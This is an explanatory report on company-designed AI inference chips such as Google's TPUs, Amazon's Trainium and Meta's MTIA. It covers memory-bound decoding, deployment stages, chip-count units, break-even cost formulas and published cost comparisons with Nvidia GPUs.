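# In-house AI inference chips at device and cloud companies, and how to tell whether they are in use

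## What an inference chip is, and what "deployed" means

An AI inference chip is a processor that runs an AI model after training has finished. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference uses those weights to answer a question, rank a news feed or write code. An accelerator is any chip that does this arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor. Most companies buy merchant chips, which are accelerators sold on the open market, chiefly by Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Huawei also design their own. Because in-house chips mostly go into their owners' datacenters, outsiders have no sales figures and must infer from indirect evidence how many exist and whether they are in use.

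A chip can be made and delivered without being put to use, as a case from Apple illustrates. Tom's Hardware reported that in October 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, announced that AI servers from a new factory in Houston had begun shipping to the company's datacenters. A little over four months later, MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that some of Apple's AI servers were still in warehouses, uninstalled. The report relies on unnamed former employees, AppleInsider noted, and does not mention the Houston servers. If the report is right, Apple had designed, made and taken delivery of chips that it had never used to process a request.

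### The two phases of inference

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. Each weight fetched from memory serves every token of the prompt, so the arithmetic units stay busy and their speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. Ma and Patterson of Google describe prefill as often compute-bound and decode as inherently memory-bound in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). They add that the two phases often run on different servers, so a given chip may handle only one phase of a request.

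Take Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight it occupies 140 gigabytes, by the table in Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*; at one byte per weight, a common economy, it occupies 70. Google's Ironwood chip, the seventh generation of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), reads 7,370 gigabytes a second from its memory, a figure that Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, take from the published specifications. Then:

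70 GB ÷ 7,370 GB/s ≈ 0.0095 seconds per token

One user therefore gets at most about 105 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations in total. At its peak of 4,614 trillion operations a second, Ironwood would finish them in 0.03 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units would be idle over 99 per cent of the time.

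Owners recover some of that idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means serving many users together so that they share each reading of the weights. On the figures above, Ironwood would need about 310 simultaneous users before arithmetic rather than memory limited its speed. Long conversations limit batching because each user needs a separate key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far, which the chip must also reread at every step. For a model of this shape, Patel and Singh compute a cache of 43 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Reading it along with the weights lowers the maximum speed for one user from 105 tokens a second to about 65, and Ironwood's 192 gigabytes of memory have room for only two such caches beside the weights.

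Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, make batching harder still, because each sub-network handles only a fraction of the users' tokens. In Yuan and Long's figures, eight Nvidia H100s running DeepSeek-R1 use about 0.6 per cent of their peak arithmetic, while DeepSeek's own production system, which spreads the model over 144 chips and thousands of users, reaches 20 to 25 per cent. Yuan works for a company and the paper promotes a rival kind of chip, but the ratios come from simple division and are easy to check. A chip can serve customers all day while using only one per cent of its peak arithmetic, so low arithmetic utilisation does not show that a chip is idle.

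### What a specialised chip gains and gives up

If memory is the bottleneck, an inference chip should have more and faster memory, and can have less computing power. In January 2026 Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had designed a GPU (the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells) or a TPU solely for language-model inference. Google has since split its eighth generation of TPUs into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving. According to the specifications in Tom's Hardware, the 8i has a third more memory than the 8t, reads it about a third faster, and has a fifth less peak computing power. It also has three times as much SRAM, the small and very fast memory on the processor. Google says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it sized the SRAM for the key-value caches of reasoning models.

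Few in-house chips are built only for inference, and a chip's name is not a reliable guide to its use. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first two generations of the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator both focus on inference.

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight accelerators. Running a small Llama model for few users at a time, the wafer-sized chip from the start-up Cerebras took 23 per cent of the H100's time per token, and the chip from Groq, another start-up, took 30 per cent. Both chips keep the weights in SRAM. But a Groq chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, so a 70-billion-weight model has to be spread over hundreds of them, and Groq's advantage in decode disappeared once the paper's modelling included the time chips spend passing data to one another.

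The drawbacks are mostly in software. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for writing AI models, has more than 3,000 operators. Groq's software supported a few hundred, and lacked the usual one for attention, the central operation of a language model. Golden and colleagues spent about a year and a half getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks, and in the end only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. The Cerebras machine also drew 80 per cent of its rated power when idle, compared with 20 per cent for Nvidia's GPUs.

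This seems to carry over only partly to an in-house chip. These were outside researchers trying to run ordinary models on start-ups' hardware, whereas Google or Meta can write software for the handful of models it serves most. The same team also ranked the TPU's software among the most mature after that of the GPUs. But a company that builds its own chip gives up the freedom to change its plans. Patel and Singh conclude that specialised chips win at scale on stable, high-volume work, and a chip takes so long to design that the work may have changed by the time the chip arrives.

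### Who makes one

The company whose name is on the chip does only part of the work. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales, Google designs the architecture of the TPU, and Broadcom, its main design partner, turns that into a layout that a factory can print. Broadcom then orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and sells them to Google. Amazon does more of the design itself, having bought the design house Annapurna Labs, and pays smaller sums to Marvell and Alchip. Huawei now relies on the Chinese foundry SMIC because American export controls cut it off from TSMC.

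To work as an accelerator, a processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside it. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The memory and processor are then joined in one unit through advanced packaging, which for most of these chips means TSMC's CoWoS process. An assembler mounts the finished packages on boards and builds the boards into servers and racks. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that packaging was a tighter constraint than printing wafers by May 2026, and that Nvidia had secured roughly 60 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, compared with about 15 per cent for Broadcom.

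This division of labour makes it harder for owners to keep their chips secret, which helps outsiders. An owner can say nothing about its chips, but its suppliers report revenue to their own shareholders, and each handover leaves a record at another company.

### Seven stages from design to use

"Deployed" can mean anything from the hardware having arrived to most of a company's users depending on it. The following list divides deployment into seven stages.

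| Stage | What has physically happened | Who outside the owner could notice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Taped out | The finished design has gone to the foundry; no chip exists | Staff at the foundry and design partner; trade press, if someone talks | The first chips fail, or the owner changes or cancels the design |
| 2. Sampled | The foundry has made a few chips, and engineers run test models on them | Memory and board suppliers, who test their parts with the samples | Faults force a revision; the software turns out slow |
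| 3. In volume production | Processors and memory pass through the packaging lines in quantity | Investors who read suppliers' accounts; analysts who follow packaging orders | Too many chips come out faulty; memory or packaging runs short |
| 4. Delivered | Servers have reached the owner's datacenter or warehouse | Assemblers and freight firms | No building with power is ready for them |
| 5. Installed and powered | Servers stand in racks with electricity, cooling and a network | Power companies; analysts of satellite images, who see the building and its cooling plant but not the chips | The machines run only tests, or stand idle |
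| 6. Serving real requests | Users' prompts reach the chip and its answers go back | Cloud customers who rent the chip by name; users with a technical means of checking | The trial stays small, or the owner moves the traffic back to merchant chips |
| 7. Carrying a known share of the owner's inference | The owner sends a measured fraction of its work to the chip | Nobody, unless the owner publishes the fraction or lets someone audit it | The share shifts with each new model or purchase of merchant chips |

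An announcement can come at any point, so it is not on the ladder. Google tends to unveil a TPU when production is already under way. In Epoch AI's reconstruction, the TPU v5e was in volume production months before its public preview in August 2023. Amazon announced Trainium4 in December 2025, a year or more before its planned release.

Projects run into trouble in the early stages more often than press releases suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 was delayed by about six months after OpenAI asked for design changes, that Tesla broke up the team behind its Dojo chip in August 2025 even though it had working chips, and that only around 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were usable. These are press accounts, and the Huawei figure in particular is contested.

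The middle stages cause the most confusion because the same batch of chips can enter three different counts at three different times. Estimates based on packaging orders run ahead of deliveries. Epoch AI counts TPUs that Broadcom has made, and warns that they may not yet be running in Google's datacenters. Chips can also sit unused long after delivery. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in late 2025 that his problem was not a shortage of chips but "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because he lacked buildings with power. He was talking about GPUs, but in-house chips need powered buildings too. Companies' wording is often ambiguous about the stage. When Amazon stated in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", it could have meant stage four or stage five.

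Evidence for a later stage usually supports the earlier stages too, but evidence for an early stage says less about the later ones. Proof that a chip answers users' requests also proves that someone made, delivered and powered it, while a supplier's revenue doesn't show that the chip is in use. Proof of use doesn't show how many chips are running, because a few hundred samples can serve real traffic and so reach stage six. The share at stage seven depends on the unit used to measure it, such as requests or tokens. A chip that handles short, simple queries could serve most of a company's requests but process very few of its tokens.

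### Units of count

A die is a single piece of silicon. A package, which is what most people mean by a chip, holds one or more processor dies together with their memory. A server holds multiple packages. A standard H100 server has eight, Nvidia's NVL72 rack has 72, and the largest Trainium3 system, which Amazon calls an UltraServer, has 144.

Nvidia's shipment figures show how much the choice of unit matters. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 6 million GPUs of its newest generation, Blackwell. According to small print on the slide, he was counting two GPUs per chip, so Epoch AI worked out that the figure meant 6 million dies in 3 million packages. Epoch AI's separate estimate from Nvidia's revenue was about 2.5 million packages, much closer to 3 million than to 6 million. News coverage left out the distinction. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble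 Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) repeated "6 million Blackwell units" and compared the 20 million that Huang expected for the new generation with 4 million of the older Hopper. A Hopper package has one processor die, so that fivefold increase is only two and a half times when counted in packages. Nvidia had by then shipped fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper ones. Nvidia also used the new counting in product names. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, pointed out that the first racks of the next generation, Rubin, would be called NVL144 while holding the same 72 packages as before. Counts of in-house chips can be ambiguous in the same way, since Ironwood is also built from two processor dies.

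Even a correct count of packages doesn't account for differences in their computing power. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, so one Ironwood counts as about 2.3. The unit is useful for adding up mixed fleets, but it measures arithmetic, and decode depends on memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak arithmetic rate, but it reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast and can generate answers well over a third faster.

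Large contracts often specify gigawatts of electrical power rather than a number of chips. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom, for example, is for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators. One gigawatt could run at most about 1.3 million chips at the 750 watts of Microsoft's Maia 200, or about 590,000 at the 1,700 watts Meta plans for its MTIA 500. The actual number would be lower because cooling, networking and the rest of each server also use power. Converting gigawatts into a chip count requires knowing which chip is used and whether the figure covers the whole site. Such contracts may also cover datacenters that do not exist yet.

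## Why companies build their own chips instead of buying Nvidia's

Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips mainly because of Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, costs about $6,400 to make. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, is about 82 per cent. The margin on an average sale may be a little lower, and a margin of 75 to 80 per cent would put the price at $25,000 to $32,000. Across these estimates, the buyer pays roughly four to six times what the chip cost to make.

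### A smaller margin in place of a larger one

A company that designs its own chip still pays a supplier's margin, but that margin can be smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom spends $4,600 to $5,500 on each Ironwood TPU and sells it to Google for about $12,000. That puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at about 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65. At Nvidia's margin of 82 per cent, an Ironwood would cost Google about $27,000, or some $15,000 more.

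These figures are rough, and they come from parts prices and remarks on earnings calls. The bank UBS estimated Broadcom's margin on custom chips at 55 per cent. In early 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that it was as low as 45 to 50 per cent. Other estimates of Ironwood's price range from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI's $12,000 estimate covers the chip module but not networking.

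Broadcom has less pricing power than Nvidia because Google owns the chip architecture and can take it to another design partner. Google has partly done this for the eighth generation by running a parallel project with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek. MediaTek takes a much lower margin and, unlike Broadcom, adds no markup to the cost of memory, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Patel also thought that MediaTek was weaker than Broadcom in networking and that the switch put the new chip's schedule at risk.

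SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon pays even less, about $4,000 for a Trainium2, partly because Amazon does more of the design itself and its partners earn thinner margins. But a Trainium2 has only about two-thirds of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput and half the B200's memory, so a lower price per chip doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to use. Nvidia's margin also pays for the engineers who design its chips and write its software, and a company that builds its own chips instead has to hire such engineers itself.

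### How many chips pay for a design

Suppose a company builds N chips of its own, and each does r times as much useful work as one merchant chip. The N chips then replace r·N merchant chips, which would have cost r·N·p at a price of p each. The in-house chips cost c each, plus a development cost of F that does not depend on how many the company makes. The two bills are equal when

r·N·p = F + c·N

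and therefore

N = F / (r·p − c)

The term in brackets is the saving on each in-house chip, and N is the number of those savings needed to recover F.

At p = $35,000 per B200, c = $12,000 per in-house chip and an assumed development cost F of $1 billion, a chip that does 90 per cent of a B200's work saves $19,500, and the company breaks even at about 51,000 chips. By then it has spent $615 million on chips and $1 billion on development, about the price of the 46,000 B200s they replace. If the chip does half a B200's work, the saving falls to $5,500 and the break-even point rises to about 182,000 chips. At 30 per cent, each chip costs $1,500 more than the GPU capacity it replaces, so each additional chip adds to the loss. The company can recover its development cost only if r, the share of a B200's work that each chip does, is greater than c/p, here about 0.34.

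| Work per chip relative to a B200 (r) | F = $0.5 billion | F = $1 billion | F = $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26,000 chips | 51,000 | 128,000 |
| 0.7 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 91,000 | 182,000 | 455,000 |
| 0.3 | never | never | never |

The range for F comes from what people in the industry told reporters. The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, puts the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at about $500 million. An earlier Reuters estimate, repeated in Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*, was up to $500 million for one version, which software and surrounding hardware could double. That makes $1 billion a cautious figure for a single generation. *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, puts the whole investment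 at two to five times the design budget, but this includes fabrication and packaging, which the formula already counts in c.

If a company's first attempt fails, repeating the tape-out adds little to the fixed cost F. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts a tape-out at tens of millions of dollars and about six months. The delay probably matters more than the money, because Nvidia will be closer to releasing its next generation by then. F also recurs with each generation, and experience with one chip only partly reduces the cost of the next. A company that wants a new chip every year therefore has to reach its break-even volume every year.

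Amazon appears to be well past break-even. If a Trainium2 does about two-thirds of the work of an H100, and an H100 sells for $25,000, Amazon would break even on $1 billion at about 80,000 chips. It says it has landed 1.4 million. The weakest part of this estimate is r, the two-thirds ratio, because it compares peak arithmetic, while decode depends mostly on memory.

Some published break-even estimates are much more optimistic. Live in the Future calculates that OpenAI could recover a $500 million design cost in 24 days, based on inference spending of $15 billion a year and a claimed saving of 50 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the 24 days start only once OpenAI has moved all its inference to the new chip, and the 50 per cent figure comes from early testing.

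### Power, software and idle chips

Every chip also needs a rack, power and cooling. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, point out that the equipment around the chips often costs as much as the chips do. A slower chip is therefore less of a bargain than its price suggests, because its owner has to house more of them. In their model, when servers and infrastructure each make up half the cost of the faster system, the slower system's relative cost is

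(server price ratio + 1) / (2 × throughput ratio)

A server with 40 per cent of the price and 70 per cent of the throughput of an Nvidia server costs the same per unit of output. Below half the throughput, even a free server works out more expensive. The paper quotes Huang's boast that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough", which can be literally true under these assumptions.

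The same correction fits the break-even formula. If housing and powering any chip over its life costs h, the formula becomes

N = F / (r·(p + h) − (c + h))

At r = 0.9, the break-even rises only from 51,000 chips to 62,500, even with h at $35,000, the price of the GPU itself. At r = 0.5, the chip can never break even once h exceeds $11,000. A cheap, slow chip makes sense only if it also has a lower h because it draws less power or packs more densely into a rack.

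The value of r changes with the work. Kim and colleagues compared Intel's Gaudi 2, a merchant chip, with the H100. The Gaudi's published peak arithmetic speed is 43 per cent of the H100's. In their measurements, it reached 70 per cent of the H100's speed when multiplying large matrices (about 4,000 numbers a side) and was 1.7 times as fast as the H100 on small ones (about 1,000 a side). The Gaudi also drew less power than its rating, while the H100 ran close to its power limit on all but the smallest matrices. A buyer who calculated r from the specifications would have rejected the Gaudi for work it did faster.

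Idle time lowers r. If in-house chips are in use half as much as the GPUs they replace would have been, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the break-even rises to about 267,000 chips. In-house chips are more likely to sit idle because a company can move a GPU between training, inference and experiments, while its own chip may suit only a few models. Apple's servers, covered in a later section, are an example of low use.

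Software keeps adding to F. In *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) describe excellent TPU tools inside Google that outside customers do not get. They argue that Anthropic can do without these tools because it employs former Google compiler engineers. Most buyers can't, so their r on a TPU would start well below Google's.

### Where "44 per cent lower" and "65 per cent lower" come from

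In November 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used the firm's cost model to estimate that Google's total cost of ownership per chip is about 44 per cent lower for Ironwood than for a GB200 server, which pairs B200s with an Nvidia processor. The Decoder credited the estimate to them, but Tom's Hardware attributed it to Google in its May 2026 survey of custom chips. The 44 per cent saving applies to Google, which buys at Broadcom's price. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, and the model gives them a saving of up to about 30 per cent per chip. Because Ironwood has about 10 per cent less peak arithmetic, Google's saving is about 38 per cent per unit of peak arithmetic, although SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs come closer to their peak in practice.

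The 65 per cent figure has much weaker support. The same Tom's Hardware article gives custom chips an advantage of "up to 65%" in inference costs and names no source. A 65 per cent saving also appears in a story about the image-generation company Midjourney. Introl's *Google TPU vs NVIDIA GPU* (2025), a blog post by a datacenter contractor, reports that Midjourney cut its monthly inference bill from $2.1 million to under $700,000 by moving from Nvidia GPUs to an earlier TPU. Its only source is a website called AI News Hub. AI Tech Connect's *The Great TPU Migration* also applies the 65 per cent figure to Anthropic and Meta, but warns that it comes from secondary reporting. Even if the Midjourney story is true, it concerns one customer's rental bill, so the saving is not a measure of total cost of ownership for a company that designs its own chips.

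Better evidence came in September 2026, when SemiAnalysis published the first outside tests of Ironwood on inference, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The tests ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood, the B200 and its successor, the B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Ironwood was only about 5 per cent faster at that setting, and the rest of its lead came from its lower hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis estimated.

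SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* explains that the advantage depends on whose cost is used. It is 50 per cent at the price an outside buyer pays and 77 per cent at Google's own cost, which SemiAnalysis puts at $1.03 per chip-hour.

Nvidia won some of the comparisons. The B200 was cheaper at response times of around 30 seconds, and at the setting where Ironwood did best, users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200. Nvidia also leads when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood has no hardware for, though this makes the model's answers somewhat worse. A full GB300 rack with prefill and decode on separate chips had about a 30 per cent advantage over Ironwood at middling response times. Google's public software could not yet split the work this way efficiently. The tests used software still in private beta, which Google's engineers had helped tune for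 this one model, so the results are probably closer to what Google can achieve than to what a new customer would get.

### Bargaining power

Developing its own chip can also help a company negotiate lower prices on the chips it still buys. Reuters reported in February 2025, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI saw its first custom chip mainly as leverage over suppliers. A company that buys a million GPUs at $35,000 each would save about $1 billion from a 3 per cent discount, even if it never used its own chip. A company that buys 100,000 would need a 29 per cent discount to save as much.

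The most cited evidence of such a discount concerns OpenAI and Google's TPU. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30 per cent on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips before it had deployed any TPUs. They say Nvidia prefers to invest in its big customers because open price cuts would reduce its margins and alarm shareholders. The 30 per cent therefore seems to be an estimate of what an investment by Nvidia is worth to OpenAI, rather than a cut in the price of the chips. The threat of TPUs probably helped OpenAI, but it is unclear how much of the 30 per cent it explains, because Nvidia had other reasons to invest in a company that buys so many of its chips.

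Prices for smaller buyers are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Epoch AI cites a report that Apple, which buys few Nvidia systems, paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each rack of 72 GB300 chips, while HSBC analysts put the usual price at $3 million. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same equipment.

If a company uses its in-house chip to bargain down Nvidia's price, the chip becomes harder to justify. A 30 per cent cut in the price p would nearly double the break-even at r = 0.9, from 51,000 chips to about 100,000. The company could then do best by developing a chip good enough to worry Nvidia and making relatively few of them. This gives outside observers a reason to distrust announcements, because a company gains even from a chip that only looks ready.

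### Supply, fit and timing

Some companies want their own chips because they can't buy enough from other suppliers. NDTV linked Anthropic's interest in designing chips to a global shortage. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In a shortage, a company may have no alternative to an in-house chip, and the break-even formula is then too strict. A chip with r below 0.34 could still be worth making if it serves customers the company would otherwise turn away.

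Patel and colleagues think Google controls its hardware supply better than rivals that depend on Nvidia's favour. They add that a shortage of power, rather than of chips, limited Google's TPU deployment, partly because Google could take up to three years to sign a contract with a new datacenter supplier.

Meta is the clearest example of a company that benefits from designing a chip for its own models, because it ranks posts and advertisements for billions of people with models it knows well. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* gives specifications for the next generations of its chip. Between the MTIA 400 and the MTIA 450, Meta doubled the memory speed but raised 8-bit arithmetic speed by only a sixth. A vendor that also sells to people training models would be unlikely to make that choice. The section on Meta's chips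 covers its measured savings.

Companies that design their own chips can also choose reliability over speed. According to Patel and colleagues, Google has kept its TPUs below the performance the silicon could reach because chips pushed to their limit fail more often and broken machines cost money.

Control over timing is a weaker motive than it seems, because a company that designs its own chips still depends on its foundry and partners for the schedule. Meta can plan a new chip roughly every six months because the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 fit the same racks and network, but Microsoft's Maia 200 was delayed six months after a customer requested changes. Privacy is a motive mainly for Apple, which wants a phone to be able to check what hardware and software will handle a request before it sends any data.

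### Selling to others

A cloud company can raise N by selling or renting its chips to others. In October 2025 Anthropic committed to up to a million TPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom will sell 400,000 of them directly to Anthropic in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Google will rent out the other 600,000 under a contract that they estimate at $42 billion, or $70,000 a chip. The $70,000 covers years of electricity, buildings and service as well as hardware, so it can't be compared directly with the $12,000 Google pays for the module. It still leaves room for a good margin, so Anthropic helps pay for Google's chip design.

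Amazon can recover some of the cost of its Trainium chips by selling capacity to other companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Meta and Apple have mostly had to recover their chip costs by using the chips for their own work.

Selling chips to other companies brings back some of the costs that an in-house chip avoids. Google now needs software that outside customers can use. In September 2026 it was still preparing the public release of TorchTPU, which lets ordinary PyTorch programs run on a TPU. Developers of the main open-source serving programs also still gave Nvidia priority then when a new model came out.

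### Nvidia's case for buying

Nvidia argues on its website that buyers should compare cost per token, not chip prices. It cites SemiAnalysis tests in which its GB300 racks cut that cost by up to 35 times compared with the Hopper generation, though that figure applies to one kind of work, in which an AI agent needs very fast replies. Comparing cost per token is sound advice, and Google now relies on it too, since its best results come from the same set of tests.

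The older argument for GPUs is that they are programmable. A GPU can run nearly any model on the day the model is released, while an in-house chip may need months of work for each new kind of model. Google's needs shifted quickly. Until 2023 its main AI work was recommendation, which needs little arithmetic for each piece of data it reads. Patel and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier TPUs had less computing power than Nvidia's GPUs. After language models took over, the sixth-generation TPU caught up on arithmetic, but it had two stacks of memory when the H100 had five. Ironwood fixed the memory shortage but lacked 4-bit arithmetic, which Google added in the TPU 8i. Each correction took a full chip generation.

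The hardest argument to answer for buying from Nvidia is that it releases new chips every year. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's July 2026 tests of engineering samples, in which a Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1 delivered five times as much work per dollar as a GB200 rack. The best lead that Google's Ironwood had over the B200 was 50 per cent at an outside buyer's price and 77 per cent at Google's own cost. The tests used different models and settings, so the results are not directly comparable, but a gap as large as these figures suggest would outweigh any saving on Broadcom's margin.

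Huang has promised that Rubin will run at a tenth of Blackwell's cost. A custom chip that costs half as much to run as Blackwell would then cost five times as much to run as Rubin. Live in the Future makes a similar point but wrongly concludes that the custom chip's 50 per cent advantage would shrink to 5 per cent. The in-house designer can keep up only by having a new chip of its own ready, which is why F recurs and why a six-month delay is so expensive.

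Resale value should also favour Nvidia, because thousands of companies could use a second-hand GPU but almost nobody outside Meta could use an MTIA. If a GPU's first owner could resell it for 10 per cent of its purchase price, the break-even at r = 0.9 would rise from 51,000 to about 61,000 chips. This argument is weaker if the previous one is right, because a fivefold improvement in each generation would leave old GPUs worth very little.

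### How Nvidia has responded

In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy Google's TPUs, Nvidia posted on X that it was a generation ahead of the industry and that custom chips suit only particular frameworks or functions. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia is so spooked by Google's sudden AI comeback that it's posting*, took the post as a sign that the company was nervous.

Nvidia's commercial moves have mattered more. It has invested in AI laboratories and in smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Patel and colleagues argue that the investments in cloud companies give those companies a reason not to host Google's TPUs. Nvidia has also moved from selling chips to selling whole racks with networking and cooling included, which gives rivals more to match. By spring 2026, Huang was stressing racks and supply contracts more than CUDA, the programming software that had long tied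 developers to Nvidia.

Nvidia also has a way to earn money from its customers' chips. NVLink Fusion opens Nvidia's chip-to-chip network to other companies' processors. Amazon's Trainium4 will support it, so one cluster can mix Trainium chips with GPUs. *What Changed in AI Infra* (2026), an automated digest from gentic.news, reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell, Amazon's design partner, in connection with NVLink Fusion.

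Despite these moves, customers are still building their own chips while continuing to buy Nvidia's. Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy millions of Nvidia chips, and a month later announced four generations of its own. According to the forecasts in Tom's Hardware's May survey, shipments of custom chips will grow by 45 per cent in 2026 and shipments of merchant GPUs by 16 per cent, with Nvidia still holding about 70 per cent of the market.

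### Why packaging and memory limit both sides

A company that designs its own chips still has to wait for manufacturing capacity. Google's and Amazon's chips go through the same TSMC packaging lines as Nvidia's. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity for this packaging, called CoWoS, at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives a higher 2026 target of 120,000–130,000, but even that would not quite double capacity in a year.

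Nvidia is well placed to compete for this capacity. On the figures above, it makes about $28,600 in gross profit on each B200 it packages, while Broadcom makes about $7,000 on each TPU, so Nvidia can afford to pay more or commit earlier. Companies that buy GPUs have no say in which foundry makes them, but some companies that design their own chips have turned to other foundries. Tesla, for example, has a $16.5 billion agreement for Samsung to make its AI6 chip.

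Memory is scarce in the same way. The HBM market roughly doubled, from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, which puts Ironwood's 192 gigabytes at $1,900 to $3,800, a large part of the module's total manufacturing cost of about $5,000.

A rise in memory prices therefore hurts in-house chips more. If the price doubled from $15 to $30 a gigabyte, an Ironwood and a GB200, which have the same amount of memory, would each cost about $2,900 more to make. Nvidia could absorb the increase, keep the GB200's price at $35,000 and still have a margin above 70 per cent. Google would pay about $14,900 for an Ironwood if Broadcom passed the increase on at cost, and about $19,200 if Broadcom applied its usual margin. In the second case, an Ironwood would have to do at least 55 per cent of a B200's work to be worth making, up from 34 per cent.

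## Google's TPU: counting chips from a supplier's revenue

Google began running its first TPU in its datacenters in 2015 but did not announce it until May 2016. It still doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. The best public estimates start from the financial accounts of Broadcom, Google's main design partner. They can narrow the number of chips made to a range of about a factor of two, but they can't show what the chips are doing. Google eventually described the first TPU's work in detail, but didn't say how many it had built.

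### The first TPU

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Google had discussed special chips for its datacenters since 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare processors. In 2013, a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force Google to double its datacenters' computing capacity. In response, Google started an urgent project to design an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The TPU was running in its datacenters 15 months later.

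The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units. On every clock cycle, each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. At 700 million cycles a second, the peak speed is:

65,536 units × 2 operations × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Engineers call this kind of grid a systolic array. The chip loads a block of weights into the units and feeds inputs in from one side, and the units pass data to their neighbours. This saves energy because the chip reads its large on-chip memory far less often. The designers also left out caches, branch prediction and other features that make a general-purpose processor faster on average but its timing less predictable. Control circuits take up only 2 per cent of the die.

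Slow memory kept most programs far below the peak. The weights sat in ordinary memory chips that delivered 34 gigabytes a second, so each weight had to serve about 1,350 inputs before arithmetic became the limit. One of Google's programs handled 200 inputs at a time, so its maximum speed was:

200 × 2 × 34 billion ≈ 13.6 trillion operations a second

Google measured 12.3 trillion operations per second, or 13 per cent of the peak. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six programs in the paper, much as it limits decode in today's language models. The designers estimated by simulation that the faster memory of a GPU from the same period would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

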